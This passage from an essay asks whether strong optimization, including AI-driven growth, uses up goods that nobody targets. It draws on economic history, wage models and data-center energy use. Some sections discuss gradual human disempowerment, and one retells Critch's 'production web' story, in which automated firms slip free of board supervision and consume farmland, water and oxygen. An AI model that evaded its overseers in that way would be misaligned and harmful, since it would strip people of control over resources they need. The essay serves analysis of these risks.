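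The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. It is therefore fairly clear that progress has sped up, but uncertain by how much.

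METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that researchers with AI help would also need more computing power to test their ideas, and that METR's figure leaves this out. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labor alone increases the rate of progress by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. If he is right, the growth of optimizing power depends heavily on chips, which are a rival resource.

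Further acceleration looks possible either way. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

These findings can't be converted directly into a number of years. A benchmark score measures how well a model does on a set of tasks, while slack is a quantity of resources, and nobody knows how many resources each extra point would let a system free up or take. A hypothetical example shows how much the answer depends on the pace. Suppose AI closes the 38% gap between the median plant and the 90th percentile by raising the median plant's output by 1% a year. That takes about 33 years, compared with about 16 at 2% a year. If the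 rate starts at 1% and doubles every year, the gap closes during the sixth year. But METR's estimate supports one doubling in the pace of AI progress, not a doubling every year, and factories may adopt new methods much more slowly than AI companies do.

The example also assumes the best plants don't improve, although AI can discover methods that no plant uses yet. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. At no point in those 56 years would comparing existing programs have revealed that saving. Productivity gaps between plants could therefore greatly understate how much room for improvement is left for a system that is good at invention.

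A strong optimizer would probably use up the world's slack unevenly, making the fastest progress where results are easy to measure, as in data centers. Once an operator had packed every machine in a data center perfectly, the center could do more work only with better programs or with more machines, land and electricity. The operator would then have a reason to compete with a textile plant for electricity, even if the plant could still double its output with the power it already used.

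## What two centuries of economic growth show

For two centuries, firms have pursued profit and governments have pursued production. Few of them set out to help people live longer or learn to read, yet most people now do both. If pursuing an incomplete target usually destroyed whatever it left out, health and schooling should have collapsed long ago. At least at first sight, this large historical record supports the view that gains can usually be shared.

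### What rose with output

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, worked with economic historians to study how other things people value changed as output grew. Their report, *How Was Life?* (2014), tracks ten aspects of well-being since 1820 in 25 large countries and eight world regions. One is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the usual measure of output. The others are real wages, education, life expectancy, height, personal security, political institutions, environmental quality, income inequality and gender inequality.

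According to the summary of *How Was Life?* (van Zanden, 2014), reprinted by the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, the share of the world's population that could read rose from less than 20% in 1820 to about 80% in 2000, and worldwide life expectancy rose from under 30 years in 1880 to almost 70 in 2000. In a talk introducing the report, van Zanden said the correlation between GDP per person and the other indicators was generally very strong, but low or negative for inequality, security and environmental quality.

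The OECD's second volume, published in 2021, adds working hours, extreme poverty and a chapter on biodiversity. Its closing chapter, Rijpma's *A composite view on inequality and well-being*, reports correlations with GDP per person of 0.5 or more for real wages, years of education and life expectancy, and between −0.5 and −0.7 for extreme poverty. Rijpma calculates these decade by decade, so they aren't just the result of long-term trends over the two centuries.

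They still don't show that growth caused the improvements. Healthier and better-educated people also produce more, and good government may improve health, education and output together. The 2014 report finds that life expectancy rose even where GDP per person stagnated, because medical knowledge and technology spread. This fits Romer's account of ideas as non-rival, but it also means part of the gain in health didn't come from pursuing output.

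An older OECD comparison of rich countries gives another reason for caution. Countries with higher GDP per person did better on most measures of social conditions, but over the periods covered, changes in GDP per person were not significantly related to changes in those measures.

### An index that rises when species disappear

Rijpma also combines the indicators into one index of well-being. He estimates the single hidden factor that best explains how the indicators vary together, which gives more weight to those that correlate strongly with the rest. A negative weight means that the index tends to be higher where the indicator is lower.

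| Indicator | Weight in the index |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 0.99 |
| Years of education | 0.95 |
| Height | 0.76 |
| Real wages | 0.75 |
| GDP per person | 0.74 |
| Political institutions | 0.73 |
| Homicide rate | −0.13 |
| Biodiversity | −0.35 |
| Working hours | −0.77 |
| Extreme poverty | −0.77 |

Most of the signs make sense, since long hours, poverty and murder are bad, but the sign for biodiversity is odd. All else being equal, a country that loses species gets a higher score, so anyone who used the index as a target would have a reason to get rid of wildlife. This happens because biodiversity tended to be lower where people lived longer and learned more. Rijpma notes this and warns that the method can go wrong when an indicator captures a part of well-being that the others don't.

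With that caveat, the index shows that every world region improved considerably. Rijpma writes that no country in 2000 did worse than the United States in 1820. His table has one marginal exception, Nigeria, which scored 0.27 in 2000, compared with 0.31 for the United States in 1820. China's score rose from −0.45 in 1820 to 1.21 in 2000, with nearly all of the increase after 1950.

### Putting a value on longer lives and leisure

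Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, avoid letting correlations decide the weights. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. They then ask what fraction λ of American consumption would make a random life in the United States equally attractive. In a simplified version of their model, the answer is

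log λ = u·(e − e₀)/e₀ + log(c/c₀) + (v − v₀) − ½(σ² − σ₀²).

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure and σ² measures inequality in consumption. Values with a zero are for the United States, and u is the value of a year of life in the other country. λ rises with life expectancy, consumption and leisure, and falls with inequality.

French consumption per person in 2005 was 60% of the American level. But French people lived about three years longer, worked much less and had more equal consumption. In the full calculation, each of these differences adds about 10 percentage points, which brings French welfare to 92% of the American level.

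Across the 13 countries with detailed data, the correlation between this measure and GDP per person is 0.98, though the two typically differ by about 35%. The correlation is still high because incomes vary so much between countries that a difference of a third barely affects it. Welfare also grew faster than income, averaging 3.1% a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, compared with 2.1% for income. Longer lives account for more than a percentage point of welfare growth in most of the world, though not in sub-Saharan Africa.

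This is good evidence that several goods outside GDP rose with it. But Jones and Klenow leave out the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. The OECD found that two of those three had a weak or negative correlation with GDP. Jones and Klenow's measure covers things that people consume or experience themselves and for which there are good data.

### Whether people became happier

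Happiness fits the pattern of shared gains less well. Easterlin and O'Connor (2025), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, restate a puzzle that Richard Easterlin first described in 1974. At any given time, richer people and countries are happier than poorer ones, but happiness does not trend upward as incomes grow over the long run.

Economists still disagree about whether economic growth raises average happiness. One group assembled surveys from 67 countries, covering periods of 10 to 40 years, and found that it did. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, maintains that long-run growth in GDP and long-run growth in happiness are not meaningfully correlated. An analysis on the Economics Observatory site found no significant correlation between the two in high-income countries from 2009 to 2019, but a small effect is hard to detect over a single decade.

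If Easterlin is right, growth did less good than the other indicators suggest, but he doesn't claim that it made people less happy. Happiness would then be closer to being independent of output than to trading off against it. One common explanation for his finding is that income is partly a positional good, because people judge their own income against other people's.

### Leisure fell before it rose

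Working hours show that a good such as free time can stop competing with output and instead increase as output grows. Gilmore collected about 4,300 observations from 120 countries and territories for *The working week in manufacturing since 1820*. In Western Europe, the average week in manufacturing fell from about 77 hours in the 1840s to 63 in the 1870s, 48 in the 1920s and 38 in the 2000s.

The early figures were high partly because industrialization had raised them. Gilmore cites research, mostly on Britain, which finds that urban workers before the Industrial Revolution worked 10 to 12 hours a day but only 150 to 200 days a year, or 1,500 to 2,400 hours a year. During the Industrial Revolution they worked more than 300 days a year, which at the same daily hours means at least 3,000 hours. In 2000, British manufacturing workers averaged about 1,870 hours, well within the pre-industrial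 range. The comparison is rough because the methods behind these figures differ, but much of the later gain in leisure seems to have restored what workers had lost.

Working hours fell unevenly as incomes rose. Workers demanded shorter hours early in the Industrial Revolution, and governments slowly responded. In 1833, a British law limited children under 13 to eight hours a day. Limits for men came much later. In most Western countries, manufacturing workers still worked 55 to 60 hours a week at the start of the First World War. Just after the war, new laws introduced the eight-hour day across most of the Western world, and the working week suddenly fell to about 48 hours.

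Growth made these laws much more practical, since halving poor workers' hours could have left them hungry. But growth alone doesn't explain why hours fell when they did, or why they stopped falling. Once GDP per person passes about $20,000, the manufacturing week stays close to 40 hours however rich a country becomes. American manufacturing workers worked slightly more hours in 2000 than in 1980.

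### What happened to wild animals

The total mass of wild mammals fell sharply over the same period. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals together weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, about 18 times the 60 million tonnes that the Weizmann Institute of Science, where much of the team works, gives for today's wild mammals.

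Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts humans at 36% of current mammal biomass, livestock and pets at 59%, and wild mammals at 5%. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals.

Wild mammals lost about 140 million tonnes while humans and their animals gained about 900 million, so most of the new weight can't have come at the expense of wild mammals. Our World in Data attributes the increase to fossil fuels, synthetic fertilizer, more productive crops and cleared land. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people greatly enlarged the feasible set, but the total weight of wild mammals, which almost nobody was trying to increase, still fell, as beauty does in Neth's example.

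Competition for land explains only part of the loss. By these estimates, about three-quarters of the wild mammal weight in 1850 was in the sea, where farming did not take habitat. Marine mammals have declined by about 70% since then, largely because people hunted whales and seals for oil, meat and fur. The animals themselves were the resource, as the bits are in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe. Marine mammal numbers have recovered somewhat in recent decades, after governments restricted whaling.

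Wild mammals suffered heavy losses long before modern growth. According to Our World in Data, the world probably had fewer than 5 million people when hunter-gatherers helped drive many of the largest mammals to extinction. Historical estimates of wild mammal populations are very uncertain and disputed, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that popular accounts have largely ignored this uncertainty.

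In the second OECD volume's chapter on biodiversity, van Goethem and van Zanden report that an index of human land use, based on cropland and pasture, has risen about fiftyfold since 5000 BC. More than 80% of the increase came after 1800.

They also measure abundance, the number of individuals of each species, in 11,636 vertebrate populations. Between 1970 and 2010, average abundance fell by 36% if every species counts equally, or by 61% if regions with more species count for more. These are averages of the changes in many populations, so they don't mean that 36% or 61% of all animals disappeared. Just over half of the bird, mammal and reptile species were stable or increasing, but the species in decline lost more than the others gained.

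Wildlife abundance fell by 81% in Latin America and the Caribbean and by 75% in South and Southeast Asia, but rose by 36% in Western Europe. The European rise was partly due to a low starting point, since Europe had already lost much of its wildlife by 1970. In the Netherlands, an index of 58 species fell by perhaps more than half between 1900 and the 1970s. It then rose as the country introduced conservation programs and other protections, but has not returned to its 1900 level.

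Some economists expect damage to nature to rise at first and then fall as countries grow richer, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. The Dutch figures roughly follow it, but van Goethem and van Zanden stress that growth does not produce this pattern automatically. A rich country can pay for nature reserves, but it will only do so if people want them. It may also import food and timber from places where wildlife is still declining.

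### Emissions and the price of metals

Air pollution gives a clearer comparison, because emissions of two gases from the same chimneys followed different trends. The 2014 OECD report finds that sulfur dioxide emissions per person rose as industry grew, but cleaner technology curbed them from the 1970s. Carbon dioxide emissions per person were still rising worldwide when the report came out.

Sulfur dioxide causes smog and acid rain fairly near its source, so the people who suffer from it can often complain to the government responsible. The harm from carbon dioxide spreads across the world and falls largely on people in the future. This difference probably explains part of the delay. Cost matters too, since a power plant can remove sulfur from its fuel or smoke, while carbon dioxide is the main product of burning coal.

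Several rich countries have since also cut carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions within its borders are about half their 1990 level, and its economy has grown by more than half since then. Counting the emissions from making imported goods shrinks this fall but doesn't eliminate it. But carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so a country that halves its emissions still adds to the problem, though more slowly.

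Economists have also looked for signs that growth is using up raw materials. In 1980, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that metals would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the total price after inflation was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference. All five metals became cheaper after inflation, even though the world's population had grown by about 800 million. Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

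Simon argued that high prices encourage people to find new deposits, use less of a metal or replace it. But he was also lucky with the dates. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later re-ran the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, and Ehrlich won about three-fifths of the time. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had lasted until 2011. Metal prices swing with booms and slumps, so a ten-year change in price is weak evidence about lasting scarcity.

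Even a clear win for Simon would apply mainly to the inputs of growth. Copper has owners and buyers, who profit from finding more of it and wasting less. A frog species in an unprotected forest usually has no price, so its decline doesn't give anyone a financial reason to save it. If the next copper deposit lies under that forest, mining it may even speed up the frog's decline.

### The spread of farming

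The last two centuries are also a small part of economic history. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes the spread of agriculture as an earlier case in which production and population grew while health got worse. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies could support more people, but early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease.

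Farming could spread anyway because larger groups tended to win fights over land. A valley that could feed 100 foragers might feed 1,000 farmers, who could win by numbers even if each farmer was weaker than each forager. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen this outcome, but nobody could choose for humanity as a whole.

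Competition between groups had an effect similar to that of an optimizer with a written objective, though no such optimizer was involved. It favored whatever helped groups hold territory, and individual health mattered only as far as it helped with that. This resembles Shovelain's picture of competitiveness rising at the expense of values. The case also shows that enlarging the feasible set isn't enough to make people better off. Farming produced much more food, but the extra food went to feeding a larger population.

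Assadi gives two reasons why modern experience may make competition look weaker than it is. First, income per person is now far above subsistence, so people and countries can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. Population growth could remove that surplus if economic growth reaches a limit. Second, technology has been changing so fast that competition has had little time to eliminate practices that are inefficient at any one stage. Both reasons make two centuries of rapid growth a poor guide to a world near its physical limits, though neither shows that hard competition will return.

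### Who was steering

Modern growth also differed from the optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because people kept correcting it. The people who drove growth, and many of those it affected, cared about the goods that GDP left out. As buyers, they paid for medicine and safer products, which gave even firms that wanted only profit reasons to supply them. As workers, they could strike or leave. As voters, they demanded schools, clean air and shorter hours. These corrections were a loose, slow version of the proxy updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

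The gains and losses fit this explanation fairly well. Health and schooling, which people want for themselves and their children, rose almost everywhere. Working hours fell sharply when the law changed. Sulfur dioxide, which harmed people near its source, came under control before carbon dioxide did. Wild animals, which can't buy, strike or vote, lost the most. In the Netherlands they began to recover when people with political power took up their cause.

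Income inequality doesn't follow output in any fixed way either. Rijpma finds that richer countries were more unequal than poorer ones in the early twentieth century and more equal after the Second World War, and that the correlation is now close to zero. This suggests that growth doesn't determine how equally people share its gains. Taxes, wage bargaining and social programs probably contributed to the changes.

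Steering doesn't explain all of the gains, though. China's large gains after 1950 came without competitive national elections, so voters were not essential. Its rulers may still have cared about people's health, and they certainly needed people to work and fight. Some gains also needed very little steering, because preventing a disease often takes few resources once somebody has discovered how. These cases support the view that many goods are compatible over a wide range.

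The total mass of domesticated mammals is about five times what it was in 1850, because people want meat, milk and wool. Livestock numbers rose with output because the animals were part of the target, but that doesn't mean their lives got better. A farmer has a reason to keep a pig healthy enough to sell, but may have no financial reason to give it room to turn around.

The record therefore refutes the claim that pursuing one good always reduces the others. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the remaining views, because their predictions for this period are similar. Someone who thinks competition is the default can point to the wild mammals and attribute the gains in health to people's power to demand them. If someone instead thinks tradeoffs bind only under strong optimization, they can say that firms and governments optimized too weakly to use up the slack.

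To tell these views apart, we would need to see what happens when a powerful optimizer doesn't need anyone's consent. Humans have been in roughly that position with respect to wild animals, and the result is discouraging. Industrialization was very different, because even the harshest factory owner had to find people to run the machines.

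## Whether growth would still reach people whose work is not needed

During industrialization, growth reached most people through their wages. People who own no land have to buy food, housing and fuel, and most people have had little to sell except their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts labor's share of American output at around 60% for over a century. If machines could do all of that work more cheaply, people who depend on wages might be able to afford less land, energy and food even while total output rose.

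### What happened to horses

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human workers would lose their place in the economy as horses had. Horses had kept theirs through a century of new machines before suddenly losing it.

Railways, for example, replaced horse-drawn coaches but created other work for horses. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one by 1833. Goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, though, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

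The internal combustion engine could do nearly everything a horse did. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose from 21.5 million in 1900 to 26.5 million in 1915, then fell to 13.9 million in 1940 and 3.1 million in 1960, 88% below the peak (Kilby, 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*).

Horses could still do useful work, but that work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day, and a tractor that can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse plows one acre, it frees a fifth of the tractor's day, which is enough to haul 10 more ton-miles. The farmer will keep the horse only if that hauling earns more than the horse's upkeep costs. Tractors did make feed cheaper, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. But a horse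 also needed shelter and the farmer's time, which probably didn't get cheaper by as much.

Affection protected some horses for a while. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. By 1956 the figure was 49%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Horse numbers later recovered because Americans wanted horses for riding and company. The highest of several conflicting estimates is 9.2 million horses in 2003.

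### Where people differ from horses

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, reply to Leontief that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. People also want some things only from other people, such as a good teacher's encouragement or a live football match. Since people own the shares in private firms, directly or through retirement funds, the profits of a fully automated firm would still belong to someone.

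*What about the horses* adds that people can use new technology. Farmers, unlike horses, can drive tractors, which is why they still earn a living even though food prices have plummeted. But an AI system that could do any job could drive the tractor too. One commenter on the post points out that raising a new worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI system takes about 20 minutes. People would need a large advantage at a task to make up for that difference.

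### A model in which wages hold up

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what would happen to wages if machines could do every job. It assumes that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to do all valuable work with enough computing power. It also assumes that computing power is finite at any time but grows without limit.

Some work in the model is a bottleneck, meaning output can't keep growing unless that work also expands or becomes enormously valuable. Energy production is a likely example. Restrepo proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may remain the only workers in other jobs, such as hospitality, but only because they work for less than the necessary computing power would cost.

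If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the supply of computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from each unit. Workers earn the value of the computing power they save. Suppose there are 100 workers, each replaceable by one unit of computing power, and A is 1. With 100 units of computing power, output is 200 and workers earn half of it. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000. Each worker still earns 1, so labor's share has fallen to 1%.

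A tiny share needn't mean low pay. Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to. They would produce as much as 1% of the workforce earned before AGI. If they were contributing less than that in the AGI economy, their move would raise total output. But Restrepo assumes that a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their contribution, and therefore their pay, must be at least that high.

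The proof covers workers as a group, so some could still lose badly. If computing power is plentiful and the pace of automation depends on new algorithms, wages for a skill drop suddenly when machines can do the last task that requires it.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption by capping computing power. If the cap is too low to replace everyone doing some essential physical task, people would keep doing part of it however good the algorithms become, and their work would stay scarce.

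### A model in which wages fall below subsistence

The zone in Restrepo's proof needs no land, fuel or water. He acknowledges that the argument fails if output depends on other finite resources, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds his model around such a resource. Output is

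Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where L is labor, including AGI workers, K is capital, W is a fixed amount of land and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. A worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add. If labor and capital both grow by a factor of s, the wage is multiplied by s⁻ᶜ, so it falls.

Suppose c is 0.1 and both labor and capital grow a thousandfold. Output and land rent each rise about 500-fold, while the wage halves. A field that used to rent for a tenth of a worker's wage now rents for a hundred times the wage. Better technology that doubled A would restore the wage, but it would also double rents, so the field would still rent for a hundred times the wage.

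In an economy with only human workers, starvation sets a floor under wages, because deaths reduce the supply of labor until pay recovers. AGI removes that floor. Firms can keep adding AGI workers until the wage only just covers the energy each one uses, and that wage might be less than a person needs to live.

Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up for many years, but he doesn't think it can do so forever. Even 1% productivity growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Living standards wouldn't necessarily fall with wages, because people could also live on dividends, government payments or charity.

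In both models, machines can do every job. The results differ because Barnett includes an essential resource that investment can't increase, whereas in Restrepo's main model only computing power and human skill are scarce. Restrepo thinks that AGI would limit the problem by expanding the supply of land and energy. Barnett would presumably reply that this works only until technology approaches its physical limits. So they disagree largely about timing, which fits the view that tradeoffs become unavoidable only once spare resources run out.

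Rising wages wouldn't show that the danger had passed. Kulveit and colleagues give a simplified graph, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Wages collapse because labor stops being scarce once too few tasks need people, even though people still do some tasks.

Restrepo adds that even if land is fixed, the total of wages and land rents would rise, and people own the land. Landowners would gain from this, but tenants would have to pay higher rents out of lower wages.

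### The production web

Income from property could replace wages if automated firms keep working for their owners. The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how they might stop doing so in a story about a "production web". Companies in construction, utilities, manufacturing and other industries automate their management and trade more and more with one another, because automated firms close deals faster. Consultation between each board of directors and its automated chief executive slows the company down, so the board supervises the system less and less. Every board wants the others to stop, but they never reach an agreement. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but the machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

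Paul Christiano replied that competition explains why firms would produce and invest a lot, but not why the proceeds would stop going to shareholders. A firm whose AI did what its owners wanted would also automate fully and trade with other automated firms. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them for the owners as it had to build factories. In Christiano's view, the scenario ends badly only because individual AI systems don't do what their owners want, which is the ordinary problem of AI alignment.

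Critch answered that each system could start out only slightly wrong and get worse as its board gave up supervision to stay competitive. He also thought that firms whose only goal was growth could get ahead early, though he agreed with Christiano that supporting people would take only a tiny share of resources in the long run.

Serving people seriously handicaps a firm only while their needs take up a large part of what it earns. Suppose two firms of equal size earn 10% a year on their assets. One reinvests everything, and the other pays 1% of its profits to its owners. After a century, the second firm is only about 9% smaller than the first, and both have grown more than 12,000-fold. But if the owners need half the profits to live on, the second firm is about 60% smaller after just 20 years.

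Christiano's reply seems right about firms that stay under their owners' control, but it doesn't cover everything the owners value. Another participant in the discussion noted that a company can raise its share price while poisoning its own shareholders. The reply also offers little to people who own no shares. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. If those people could no longer live on wages, they would depend mainly on the government.

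### When governments need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need workers to tax, officials to run their offices and soldiers who will obey orders. Those needs gave governments reasons, besides elections, to pay for schools and extend political rights. If AI systems did the work and taxes on the profits funded the state, those reasons would weaken. Revolt, the last resort on Brynjolfsson and McAfee's list, would also be harder against automated police and soldiers.

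The main real-world comparison is with rentier states, which fund themselves with income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can give less weight to what citizens want, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison probably understates the problem, since even an oil state needs people to staff its army.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might still be abundant, because it depends mostly on cheap computation.

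Redistribution could prevent the second outcome, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would leave people relying on the state just as the state came to rely less on them. They don't think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while important work still needed people, governments and firms would still have reasons to look after them.

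Restrepo suggests either providing a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays a dividend to each eligible resident. In 2014 the dividend was $1,884, far too little to live on.

Alaska shows that a government with oil money can share it widely. But when Alaskans approved the fund by two to one in 1976, they already had the vote and the state still needed their work. Alaska is weaker evidence of what a government would do if it needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their labor. People who want to spread the ownership of AI would therefore do better to try while employers and governments still depend on people's work and taxes.

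## Whether AI's demand for power, chips, land and water takes from other uses

In Barnett's model, AI eventually outbids people for land and energy. AI doesn't yet do this on a large scale, but it already uses electricity, memory chips, land and water that people want for other things. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. It expected them to invest 75% more in 2026.

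If supplies were fixed, all the resources this takes would come from other users. But suppliers can respond by building power plants and chip factories, so the outcome depends on who grows faster. Suppose AI uses a share a of some resource, AI's use grows at a yearly rate g, and the total supply grows at a rate r. The amount left for everyone else shrinks if

a × g > r.

If AI uses 10% of a resource's supply and doubles its use in a year, the supply has to grow by at least 10% for other users to keep what they had.

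### Electricity

Data centers, including those that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. Use by AI-focused data centers rose by 50%.

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 3% from 2024, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centers accounted for about 70 TWh of the roughly 830 TWh increase, and everyone else used about 760 TWh more. In the inequality, a × g was about 0.25%, far below the 3% growth in supply.

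Data centers' share of the world's electricity use will grow, but from a low level. In April 2026 the IEA forecast that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a newer IEA forecast of roughly 1,000 TWh.

Better efficiency has not slowed this growth much. The IEA estimates that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If that applied to everything AI-focused data centers did in 2025, they did about 15 times as much work as in 2024 with 50% more electricity. Simple text answers now use so little electricity that replacing every conventional internet search with one would take less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity per request, and people are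 using these services more. Most of the savings have gone into more computation, as one would expect from an optimizer that can always use more.

World totals also hide local shortages, because electricity is hard to move without power lines. In the United States, data centers will account for about half of the growth in electricity demand this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030 report finds*. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that the 140 data centers proposed in Britain could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Developers won't build all of them, and they often request a larger grid connection than a new data center uses at first. Still, if even a fifth of this demand materialized, Britain would need another 10 gigawatts at peak times or would have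 to persuade other users to cut back.

### Why the same data center can raise or lower bills

A new data center doesn't necessarily make electricity more expensive for its neighbors. Much of the cost of a power system is fixed, because the lines and plants cost about the same however much electricity people use. Another large customer can pay part of that cost, but it can also require new lines and plants.

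Suppose a region's power system has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, so it needs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data center then plans to buy 250 GWh a year. If existing equipment can't supply this, new equipment adds $50 million a year.

| Case | Fixed costs shared by all customers | Electricity sold | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
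| No data center | $100 million | 1,000 GWh | 10 cents |
| Spare capacity | $100 million | 1,250 GWh | 8 cents |
| New equipment, all customers pay | $150 million | 1,250 GWh | 12 cents |
| New equipment, data center uses a fifth of what it planned | $150 million | 1,050 GWh | 14.3 cents |
| New equipment, data center pays for it separately | $100 million | 1,250 GWh | 8 cents |

The data center lowers the shared cost in a region with spare capacity. In a region without any, it can raise the shared cost unless it pays for the new equipment itself. If all customers share the cost of that equipment, they still come out ahead as long as it adds less than $25 million a year. One study could therefore find that growing demand lowered bills when a region had idle power plants, while another found the reverse in the same region a few years later.

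The IEA gives the same explanation of why prices rise in some places and fall in others. It warns that data centers are especially risky for other customers because they are built quickly and nobody knows in advance how much power they will use. It recommends charging them rates that share the costs of new lines and plants fairly, and connecting them sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

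Prices don't reflect everything people lose when AI uses more power. Semafor reports that the Trump administration has pushed to delay the retirement of coal plants to meet demand from data centers. The extra supply keeps electricity available for other users, but people who live downwind breathe dirtier air. Expanding the supply of electricity here takes from clean air, an omitted good. The global effect is still modest. The IEA projects that emissions associated with data centers will double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the electricity sector.

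### How fast the power supply can grow

Suppliers are responding, but slowly. The slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) show years-long delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, faster than factories could expand.

Some American data center developers are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site from natural gas. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand, so a data center that needs 100 megawatts would have to install 130 to 170. These developers then compete with power companies for turbines instead of for grid power.

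The power grid also has a good deal of spare capacity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) estimates that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect, and that better use of existing grids could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them. AI can help find this capacity, for instance by predicting when a line can safely carry more power.

AI could leave more energy for other uses by saving more than it consumes. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that final users consume worldwide. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects data centers to use in 2030. But the estimate assumes that energy companies and factories overcome the barriers to using AI, including a lack of digital skills that is holding many of them back. The IEA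 also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving.

### Memory chips

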